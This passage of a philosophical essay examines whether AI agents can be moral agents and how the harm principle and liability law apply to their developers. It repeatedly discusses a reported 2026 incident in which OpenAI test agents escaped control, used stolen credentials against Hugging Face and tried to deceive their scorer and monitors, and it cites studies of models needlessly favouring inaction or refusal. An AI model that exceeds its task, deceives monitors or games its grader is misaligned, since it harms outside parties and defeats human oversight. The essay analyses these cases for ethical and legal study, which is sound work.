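List thinks a well-organised company can meet all of these conditions, because it has procedures for judging whether a plan is permissible and for acting on that judgment. Dai doubts that a robot arm moving a bowl to the sink faces a morally significant choice or could judge one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 are better candidates, because they had to choose whether to use stolen credentials to read another company's private data, and that choice is morally significant.

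They also had much of the evidence they needed to judge it, since many acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. It is less clear whether they understood why the damage would matter to anyone.

Control is harder to assess. Dai points out that a system may represent one option as better and still be unable to act on that judgment. A chatbot might judge that a user needs an ambulance but have no means of calling one. The agents at Hugging Face did have the means to refuse to join the attack, and at least one refused. But this is weak evidence of control, which requires that an agent's judgment affect its choice, because random sampling could make an occasional run refuse whatever the agent judged. We blame people who knowingly do wrong because we assume they could have acted on their judgment, and nobody has established that the agents could have.

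In his later work on AI, List explicitly requires a responsible agent to be able to judge what is right and wrong and respond appropriately. He thought existing systems might not yet meet this requirement, but that electronic hardware is no obstacle in principle. He also borrows Pettit's word "conversable" for an agent that others can challenge with moral reasons and that can justify itself in reply. Chatbots look highly conversable, since they will discuss their conduct at length. But if the reasons a model gives did not cause its behaviour, arguing with those reasons may not change it.

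### Moral agency without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set a much lower standard in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). According to Semler's *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), they require only interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. Roughly, this means that the system and its surroundings affect each other, the system can change its state without an outside prompt, and experience can change the rules it follows. They count such a system as a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no mental states.

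Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. They give the example of a dog that finds people lost in the wilderness. The dog is the source of something good, but it is only playing a game and deserves no moral credit. In their view, people can hold a program accountable by identifying it as the source of a harm and then correcting, isolating or deleting it, but responsibility, in the sense that involves praise and blame, also requires a mind.

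The best argument for this view is practical. A hospital that discovers a program is giving dangerous doses has to find the source and stop it, even if philosophers still disagree about the program's inner life. But the hospital could do the same with a faulty pump without calling the pump a moral agent. Semler objects that anyone who revises the concept this way must explain why it needs revising. The revision also adds little to the harm principle, because society may already stop a program to prevent harm, and calling the program accountable gives nobody a further reason to blame it.

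### Whether a moral agent must be able to feel

Kenneth Einar Himma argued in 2009 that moral agents must be conscious, because they have to deliberate and understand moral reasons, and he thinks both require consciousness. Carissa Véliz reached a similar conclusion in *Moral Zombies* (2021). A moral zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly as a moral person does but experiences nothing. She argues that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt it. In her view, a being that feels nothing could only treat values as items on a list with numbers attached, so it couldn't act for moral reasons.

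This argument explains why a perfect record of good behaviour might not be enough for moral responsibility. Suppose a machine returns every lost wallet because its list ranks honesty above money. If someone swapped the two, it would keep every wallet, and nothing in it would resist the change. A person who came to value money more than honesty might feel some guilt about the first wallet they kept. But a machine with other commitments might reject the new ranking if it conflicted with them, even if the machine felt nothing.

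*Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) argues that a moral agent needs intentionality, responsiveness to moral reasons and autonomy, but not consciousness. Its main argument, which Gudmunsen calls the Epistemic Challenge, is that people competently judge who is a moral agent without knowing who is conscious, so consciousness can't be part of what they are judging. One reply is that people do know that other human beings are conscious. Another is that a concept can have a condition its users can't check. For example, people could tell gold from brass long before anyone knew about atomic numbers, though gold's atomic number is what makes it gold.

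Gudmunsen responds by limiting the challenge to non-humans, whose consciousness really is uncertain. This deals with the first reply but weakens the argument. Apart from companies, which have conscious members, people confidently regard few non-humans as moral agents.

Semler, whom Véliz supervised, also rejects the consciousness requirement, but examines the relevant capacities one at a time: action, the possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. People often drive without being aware of every press of the brake, so an action need not involve an experience. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything either, yet the belief can lead someone to pack a passport. Semler accepts that information must be available for memory and reasoning, which philosophers call access consciousness, and denies only that having the information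 must feel like something.

These examples show that particular actions and beliefs can occur without feeling, but they don't show that all of a being's actions and beliefs can, which Semler also needs. Any banknote might be a forgery, but there could be no forgeries if nobody had ever issued a real note. Unfelt desires might similarly depend on felt ones, as an unfelt desire for a train ticket usually depends on a felt desire to see someone at the destination. Semler can answer that desires are defined by what they do and so don't require feeling. Himma and Véliz would then have to show which part of moral judgment fails without feeling.

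Although these philosophers disagree about consciousness, none of them regards the systems they discuss as morally responsible. Gudmunsen thinks that artificial systems normally can't be both responsive to moral reasons and autonomous. A machine that gets its moral answers from people defers to them, and its designers leave it too little independence. He suggests that artificial organisms might instead evolve into moral agents. Semler argues that existing AI systems lack the mental states that intentional action requires, and have only minimal moral competence. Her claim about mental states, made in a thesis submitted in January 2025, is harder to defend for agents that pursue a plan for days and change their methods when one fails, but her doubt about moral competence doesn't depend on it.

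### The psychopath and the small child

People who know the rules are not always fully responsible for breaking them. Psychologists test moral knowledge by asking whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. By the age of about four, most children say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher permitted it, but that hitting another child would still be wrong. These children know something important about morality, yet we blame them much less than adults because they are impulsive and foresee few of the consequences of their acts.

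A psychopath may have the foresight and self-control that the child lacks. He knows that stealing an old woman's savings will ruin her, and he can wait months for the right moment, but he doesn't care. If he recognises her ruin as a reason not to steal and ignores it, he seems fully to blame. It is less clear that he understands what he has done wrong if he knows only that other people disapprove, much as a tourist knows which fork to use. The psychologist James Blair reported in 1995 that imprisoned psychopaths did badly at telling moral rules from mere conventions, but a larger study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues in 2012 found no such deficit.

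Véliz could say that psychopaths show what happens when feeling is missing. But Semler describes a long dispute between followers of Hume, who emphasise emotion, and followers of Kant, who emphasise reason. Autistic people are an important comparison in this dispute because some of them find it hard to read other people's feelings but are scrupulous about treating others fairly. This suggests that a moral agent needs some concern for doing right, which need not come from ordinary empathy. It doesn't show that a being with no feelings could have that concern.

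A current model can state more moral rules than either the child or the psychopath. It would also easily pass the test about the teacher, but its training text probably includes many discussions of that test, so passing tells us less about a model than about a four-year-old. We would learn more by checking whether moral rules consistently guide the model's decisions.

### How well models judge moral questions

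Many studies compare models' moral answers with people's. For example, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compares models' and people's preferences about whom a self-driving car should spare. *Position* (2026) objects that a match with human values doesn't show that a model can identify moral principles and apply them correctly.

Models can identify many of the considerations that matter in a moral dilemma. In an earlier project, MoReBench, philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of a dilemma should include, and leading models' answers covered only about 70% of this material. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought the comparison unfair because nobody had asked the models for a complete list. When they asked models for such lists on 100 of the dilemmas, the lists from three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what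 the philosophers had included.

However, four much smaller models did nearly as well, scoring 81.2% to 86.2%, although their ordinary answers had scored below 60%. Listing the relevant points therefore seems fairly easy for a language model. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that organising those points into a reasonable answer takes a further ability.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues examined the reasons that 13 models gave for their choices in six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. An AI judge sorted over 600 answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. It placed 86% in the top two stages, where about 20% of people's answers fall. Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B, also gave high-minded reasons for choices that seemed to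 belong to a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues suggest that models have learned to sound morally mature, and call this "moral ventriloquism".

The high scores alone don't establish this, since a philosophy student who had read about all six dilemmas would probably score well too. The mismatch between reasons and choices would be better evidence, but Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can defend either choice about the drug with reasons from almost any stage.

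Rewording a question gives a clearer test. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to four language models and 285 Americans. Where helping others conflicted with a moral rule, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In later experiments with 474 and 491 people, most of the models also tended to answer "no". For example, if your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call, a model might answer "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on it.

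404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the wording of everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by between 9.8 and 33.7. This sensitivity to wording seems to come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, while the version trained only to predict text had neither.

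These were models from 2024, and newer work suggests that size helps. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote 218 pairs of questions in which doing nothing leads to opposite results. In one pair, a friend is ready to end an injured deer's suffering. One question asks whether you will have your friend kill the deer, and the other asks whether you will stop your friend from killing it. A model that answers "no" to both lets the deer suffer in one case and die quickly in the other. Eight models did this in 6% to 55% of the pairs, and within each family the larger model did it less:

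| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55.0% (12 billion weights) | 29.8% (27 billion) |
| Llama 3.1 | 49.1% (8 billion) | 11.0% (70 billion) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 27.4% (9 billion) | 16.5% (27 billion) |

The rates would be lower for ordinary questions, because Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas on which simulated followers of different moral theories disagreed. Answering "no" to both questions can also be reasonable, since someone might think that the decision about the deer belongs to the friend and decline to interfere either way. But no such reason could justify a judgment that changes with the labels on the answers, and Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' responses.

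An agent's decisions matter more than its advice, and they can be just as unstable. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in simulated jobs. In one, an agent detects a chemical leak and must choose between intervening at once and waiting for legal review, as its instructions require. In another, it must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. The researchers wrote each of three situations in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran each combination 100 times.

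The models usually responded sensibly to the stakes. As the price of the plan rose from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it fell from 96% to 2%. But the models also responded to wording that should have made no difference. For eight of the nine models, rewording a situation without changing the stakes changed how often the model made some decision by more than 50 percentage points, and in the worst case by 99.

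Libert and colleagues conclude that such agents may not yet be the kind of thing developers can align with human values. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from three scenarios, each designed so that either choice was defensible, which makes it easier for a small difference to change the decision. People might also waver in such cases, but the study didn't include human participants. In the leak scenario, some models decided very consistently. Still, we would hesitate to blame an engineer for ignoring a leak if a different phrase in the same report would have made her act, because her decision would seem to depend on something other than the danger. On this evidence, models meet the condition about judgment only in part, and much better in some situations than in others.

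### What blame and punishment could achieve

List quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued in 2007 that we can't hold a machine responsible because we can't punish it. We can punish a company, even though it has no body to imprison, because it can lose money or its licence, and its managers and owners will mind. A model has no savings to lose and no members who would mind on its behalf.

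The most plausible purpose of punishing a model is deterrence. A model can adjust its behaviour to rewards it expects, as o3 did in Højmark and colleagues' experiment on promises, so the threat of a penalty might also change its behaviour. But the model might learn to avoid the penalty without avoiding the harm, much as many agents at Hugging Face set out to fool their scorer.

Retraining resembles reform, but it changes the weights directly and doesn't require the model to recognise that it did wrong. A developer might retrain a blameless model in the same way to make it more concise. Retribution is even harder to apply to a model, because it is supposed to make wrongdoers suffer, or at least lose something they value. If a model feels nothing and values nothing for itself, deleting it doesn't punish it.

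It is also unclear what people would be punishing. The agent that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face may well have run on the same weights as agents that took part. If so, deleting those weights would punish the refuser along with the attackers. Ending only the guilty runs would avoid this, but a run normally ends when its task does, and the company can then start an identical one. If the company deleted the weights and later restored them from a backup, it is hard to say whether that would undo the punishment.

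Blame can serve a purpose even without punishment. When someone resents a friend for breaking a confidence, they want the friend to see what was wrong with it, admit it and behave differently. A chatbot can apologize well within seconds, but unless its memory lasts beyond the conversation, the complaint won't affect how it treats the next user. An agent that recorded the complaint and acted on it for months would be a better candidate for blame. Semler thinks that even a moral agent would be unsuited to some relationships and some kinds of responsibility if it lacked consciousness. Such an agent may be unable to give people the remorse they want from whoever hurt them.

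None of this proves that a model can't deserve blame. A murderer who is about to die may be beyond reform or deterrence and still be to blame for the murder. But if blaming a model achieves little, mistakenly treating it as blameless does little harm, as long as people can still stop it. Mistakenly blaming it could do more harm, because it might draw attention away from the people who set it to work.

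### Breaching a duty without understanding it

Semler separates being able to act wrongly from being open to blame. Suppose Tommy destroys Marvin's house. If Tommy is a gust of wind or a giraffe, Marvin suffers a loss but nobody wrongs him. If Tommy is an adult human, we can ask whether he acted wrongly and whether he is to blame, and the answers may differ. Semler calls a being whose acts can be wrong a deontic moral agent, and one that can also be responsible for them a responsible moral agent.

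A four-year-old who smashes another child's toy out of spite may belong only to the first group. It makes sense to tell her, but not the giraffe, that she shouldn't have done it, because she can grasp part of the reason and will sometimes act on it. A duty is supposed to guide whoever has it, so a being that can't recognise any duty, even dimly, can't breach one, though other people may have a duty to prevent what it does.

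Some philosophers, including Judith Jarvis Thomson, have thought that a person's rights can be violated even when no moral agent is involved. On this view, Marvin could say that the giraffe violated his rights. But he could presumably say the same of a falling boulder, and few people believe that boulders violate rights.

If a future model were like the four-year-old, it could wrong people without being to blame. Its acts could then count as harm even under Feinberg's later definition, which requires a wrong but not a blameworthy one. Semler thinks existing systems can't wrong people even blamelessly, because they aren't responsive enough to moral reasons. The agents that noticed they were exceeding their task are perhaps the best evidence against her, though they may have noticed only what a grader would object to. If Semler is right, the agents did not wrong Hugging Face, and the company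 has a moral complaint only if some person or organisation wronged it.

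## How the principle applies to the people and companies behind a model

Nobody at OpenAI ordered the break-in at Hugging Face, and the agents' instructions ruled it out. Hugging Face would have an obvious complaint if someone had ordered it. In many cases where models cause harm, people built the system and switched it on, but none of them chose what it did.

### The responsibility gap

Suppose a city lets a model time its traffic lights and keep adjusting them as it learns. The developer has tested the model for two years, and the city's engineers check it every week. One evening a burst water main and a street market create a traffic pattern the model has never encountered, and the model holds a side street at red for nine minutes. Nobody wanted or expected the delay, but an ambulance is stuck there and the patient dies.

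In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called cases like this responsibility gaps. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough. When a machine keeps learning after its makers hand it over, neither they nor its operators can do that, so it seems unfair to blame any of them. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that it would sometimes choose the wrong target, the officer who sent it did not choose these soldiers as the target, and nobody can punish the aircraft. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because someone must be answerable for deaths in war.

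If a fallen tree had held up the ambulance, few people would complain that there was nobody to blame. The traffic lights are different because the city gave the model a decision that an engineer used to make and answer for. But the gap in responsibility may be smaller than it looks. Anyone could have foreseen that a system that delays traffic would sometimes delay an ambulance, even though nobody could have foreseen that combination of events. The city could have let ambulance crews override the lights.

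### Five layers of human choices

Hilbert relies on this kind of foresight to close the gap. He argues that every machine learning system starts with a goal that some person chose, and that people make further choices at each later stage. He distinguishes five layers, which would apply to the traffic lights roughly as follows:

| Layer | Who acts | What they choose | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
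| 0. Objective | Investors and developers | What the system optimises | Shorter average waits |
| 1. Training | Developers | Data, design and feedback | Two years of ordinary traffic |
| 2. Deployment | Whoever offers the system | Setting, audience and safeguards | No override for ambulances |
| 3. Use | Users | Instructions to the system | An engineer gives the main road priority |
| 4. Care after release | Users and operators | Whether to monitor and correct it | Whether anyone follows up complaints about long waits |

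For each of these people, a court would ask whether the conduct was theirs, whether it helped to cause a foreseeable kind of harm, and how much of the responsibility is theirs. The more specifically they intended the result, the more responsible they are. Hilbert takes his scale for this from American criminal law. It runs from purpose down through knowledge and recklessness to negligence.

Hilbert illustrates the scale with dice. The manufacturer of a one-sided die knows how it will land, while the manufacturer of a fair six-sided die chooses only the chances. Suppose that rolling the same number five times in a row causes some damage. Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01%, which is about right for five sixes, but the chance of rolling the same number five times, whichever number it is, is 6 × (1/6)⁵, or about 0.08%. The manufacturer can't tell which customer will roll such a streak, but if a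 million customers each roll five times, about 770 will. Without a clear warning, which might shift responsibility to the customers, the manufacturer has to answer for the design.

The developer of a chatbot is in a similar position. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hilbert calculates that this is 630,000 of its 900 million weekly users. OpenAI knows that these people use ChatGPT, even though it can't know what the model will write to any one of them.

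Developers also have some control over the risk. On a benchmark of how safely chatbots handle emotional grooming and manipulation, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 8%. GPT-5.2 scored 90% at the end of 2025, and GPT-5.4 scored 77% three months later. Hilbert infers that such scores reflect business choices, not technical limits. The drop from 90% to 77% could be an accidental result of training for something else, but a company that knows about the drop and releases the model anyway has made a choice.

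According to Hilbert, the chain of human choices would break only if a system replaced its own final goal with goals that nobody could trace to any human input. He writes that no existing system can do this. Even when one model scores another during training, somebody chose what the first model should reward.

### Human intent behind a model and intent in it

Hilbert also denies that the machine forms any intention of its own, but the layers do not show that he is right. An army chooses a soldier's training, equipment and orders, yet the soldier still acts on purpose when he shoots. Hilbert compares developers to parents, but children have intentions that their parents did not give them. Most of the agents at Hugging Face seem to have wanted to fool their scorer, which nobody at OpenAI intended. Perhaps they had no real intentions, but showing this would require examining the agents rather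 than the people who trained them.

The condition for breaking the chain is also very demanding, since no human has replaced every inherited goal with goals that owe nothing to upbringing or evolution. If an unbroken chain were enough for responsibility, the parents of a forty-year-old burglar would still be answerable for the burglaries. Hilbert could reply that a chain can be "attenuated", so the parents' share of responsibility has shrunk almost to nothing. That is surely right, but it means responsibility depends on how much the parents can still control and foresee. By that standard, developers are more responsible for what their models do than parents are for what their grown children do, because developers keep a control that parents lose.

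Even if a model had intentions, they would not necessarily excuse the people and companies behind it. When a general orders a massacre and soldiers carry it out, all of them are to blame, and the soldiers' guilt doesn't reduce the general's. So Hilbert could drop the claim that models have no intentions and keep his conclusion about companies.

Foreseeing a kind of harm falls short of intending it. Hilbert quotes Anscombe's remark that people intend the means they take to their ends. That applies to the man who burned down his garage for the insurance money, because the fire was his means of getting it. It doesn't apply to OpenAI, which had no use for an attack on Hugging Face. The company is more like a man whose bonfire sets light to a neighbour's barn because he ignored the wind. We can blame him for carelessness, but less than we would blame an arsonist. Foresight alone doesn't make someone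 careless, either. Carmakers know that some of their cars will kill people, but they are negligent only if they fail to take a precaution they should have taken.

Whether a harm was foreseeable also depends on how one describes it. Law360 reports that in the lawsuit over the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack. OpenAI may be right that it could not have known this gunman's plans, but it was almost certain that somebody among hundreds of millions of users would be planning violence. Hilbert prefers such broad descriptions, but they can make too many harms count as foreseeable, since the maker of a kitchen knife can also foresee that somebody will be stabbed.

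A reasonable compromise is to ask whether the company could have foreseen the harm in enough detail to take a useful precaution. Hilbert gives the example of a chatbot whose designer stopped it from remembering earlier messages, so it can't connect a prompt about a school shooting with later searches for a map of a particular school and local gun shops. Letting the chatbot remember those messages is a fairly obvious precaution.

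Some harms will remain that nobody could have foreseen in useful detail, such as the burn from the carefully tested radiation program. Nobody is to blame for these harms, but the victims can still get compensation. Hilbert points to the American vaccine fund, which is financed by a tax on every dose. About three out of five of its awards are settlements, made without an official decision on whether the vaccine caused the injury. A similar tax on AI systems could fund the patient's compensation without falsely blaming the hospital.

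### Treating a model's acts as intentional

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, think courts can treat what a model does as intentional for particular purposes without deciding whether it has a mind. They argue that legal intent has never depended only on what someone is thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had meant it as a joke. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer.

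American statutes also recognise contracts made by "electronic agents", even if no human reviews them at the time. If a company's AI agent orders 500 chairs overnight, the company can't refuse to pay on the grounds that no employee approved the order. Its decision to use the agent counts as intent to make the contract. On this view, the model's acts count as those of the company that uses it, and the model itself is not a legal person.

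Gervais and Nay tested AI agents and found that they kept pursuing their goals through a series of failures and developed negotiating strategies that nobody had programmed. If agents behave this way, often no human will have intended a particular act, and a court that insisted on finding someone who did could leave the other party without a remedy.

This approach works well for contracts, where the aim is to protect people who relied on what the agent did. It is riskier in criminal law, which uses intent to decide how much punishment someone deserves. If an agent steals data and the court treats its intent as the operator's, the operator becomes guilty of a theft they never planned. Gervais and Nay would instead apply the criminal law on recklessness and endangerment. That seems fairer, but the court would have to decide what risk the operator knowingly took, which is much the same question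 that Hilbert's layers raise.

### Comparing a model's behaviour with human wrongdoing

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan instead defends using negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. He prefers it to strict liability, under which a developer would pay however careful it had been. One reason is that negligence takes more account of the benefits a model brings to outsiders. A developer that had to pay for every harm but could not charge for every benefit might hold back a useful model.

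Negligence is hard to prove because a victim usually can't show which careless decision in training made a model misbehave. Ramakrishnan would therefore let the victim take the case to a jury, without further evidence of carelessness, if the model behaved much as a criminal would or clearly fell short of the safety that people can expect. The law already has a similar rule for products. If a bottle of lemonade explodes in someone's hand, a jury may infer that something went wrong at the factory, even if nobody can say what. Ramakrishnan would also make developers liable for some economic and emotional injuries when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing, which might include blackmailing a user.

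Breaking into a company with stolen passwords is a crime when a person does it. If a model behaved similarly, a jury could treat that as evidence that its developer controlled it badly, without deciding whether the model understood anything. The developer could still show that it had taken reasonable care. Hilbert would place a heavier burden on companies by presuming, if the harm was of a foreseeable kind, that the system was defective unless the company proved otherwise.

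Negligence may also cover cases that product liability does not. The agents at Hugging Face ran mostly on an unreleased research model, so there was no product on sale. Ramakrishnan lists internal use among the limits of product liability.

### The parallel with companies

List compares AI systems with companies, where responsibility gaps arose long before machine learning. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company that ran it. But a prosecution for manslaughter failed because the law then required one senior person to be guilty of the crime. Britain later passed a law that lets courts convict an organisation for serious failures in its management.

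The same approach, making the model itself liable, would close the gap for AI only if somebody gave the model money to pay damages. If the law made only the model liable, a developer could leave it without money, and victims who sued it would collect nothing.

To guard against this, List suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems work as moral agents or some arrangement transfers the liability to somebody else. Models' moral judgments are still unstable, so only the second option seems workable at present. The simplest such arrangement is to hold the developer or operator, usually a company, liable.

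### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and a hundred "Does", placeholders for people or companies that the state may identify later. It does not name a model. Bonta told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells (2026), *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). In a separate case about ChatGPT's risks to the public, Florida has sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

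Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes two kinds of claim by the state. The first is that OpenAI broke California's law against unfair and deceptive business practices. Bonta alleges that the company promised strict control of its tests but ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped. He also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights the whole community shares.

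Bonta wants the court to order safer practices, make OpenAI give up any profits from unlawful practices, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000, and the orders would matter far more than the fines. The total could be much larger if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation.

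Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He does not allege that OpenAI wanted the attack. His argument is close to what Hilbert's approach requires, and it leaves room for treating the models as agents. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes his description of models that "cheat on tasks" and "attempt to deceive monitors". A developer that knows its models pursue their goals by deception has more reason to contain them, so this language does not weaken the case against the company, even if it makes the models sound like the culprits.

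An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seems to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's reports and new safeguards since the attack. If every lab has the problem, that may show that nobody yet knows how to prevent it. It also suggests that OpenAI knew about the danger and could have delayed the tests or isolated them better. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a ruling or a formal answer from OpenAI in court, so these claims remain allegations.

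### What the harm principle allows

Mill writes that conduct is no longer a matter of individual liberty when there is "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage" to other people. A test that could release hundreds of agents into other companies' computers carries such a risk. A government may therefore require developers to isolate their tests, monitor them and report escapes, and it may forbid the release of a model that is too dangerous. These rules restrict people and companies, so a regulator has to justify them by the harm they would prevent. The regulator needs evidence about what the model is likely to do, but it doesn't have to show that the model understands or intends anything.

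Governments already restrict other machines in this way. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) describes how California ordered Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways in November 2026 after a series of traffic violations. The state did not first have to determine whether the cars had meant to break the law.

A responsibility gap also hinders blame more than it hinders restriction. After the ambulance's delay, the city can add an override for emergency crews even if nobody was at fault. By the same reasoning, the harm principle alone does not support Sparrow's ban on autonomous weapons. If autonomous aircraft bombed fewer surrendering soldiers than human pilots do, a ban would lead to more deaths, even though nobody could fairly take the blame for the deaths the aircraft still caused. Sparrow's objection rests instead on what we owe to enemies in war.

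Mill did not think every risk justifies a ban. He warned that a government's power to prevent crimes is "far more liable to be abused" than its power to punish them, and his main example was poison. The state could prohibit poison if people used it only for murder, but it also has useful purposes, so Mill preferred warning labels and a register in which the seller records the buyer's name, the quantity and the reason for the purchase. A ban on all powerful models would likewise stop much harmless and useful work, while a register of dangerous tests and escapes would restrict developers much less.

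A register could also reduce the secrecy that lawsuits may encourage. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, presumably because a plaintiff could use what they found. He therefore wants the government or neutral experts to check, before anyone is hurt, that developers are investigating and reducing the risks. If developers had to report every escape within days, they could not protect themselves by staying silent, and companies like Hugging Face would have a chance to change their passwords before the agents reached their systems.
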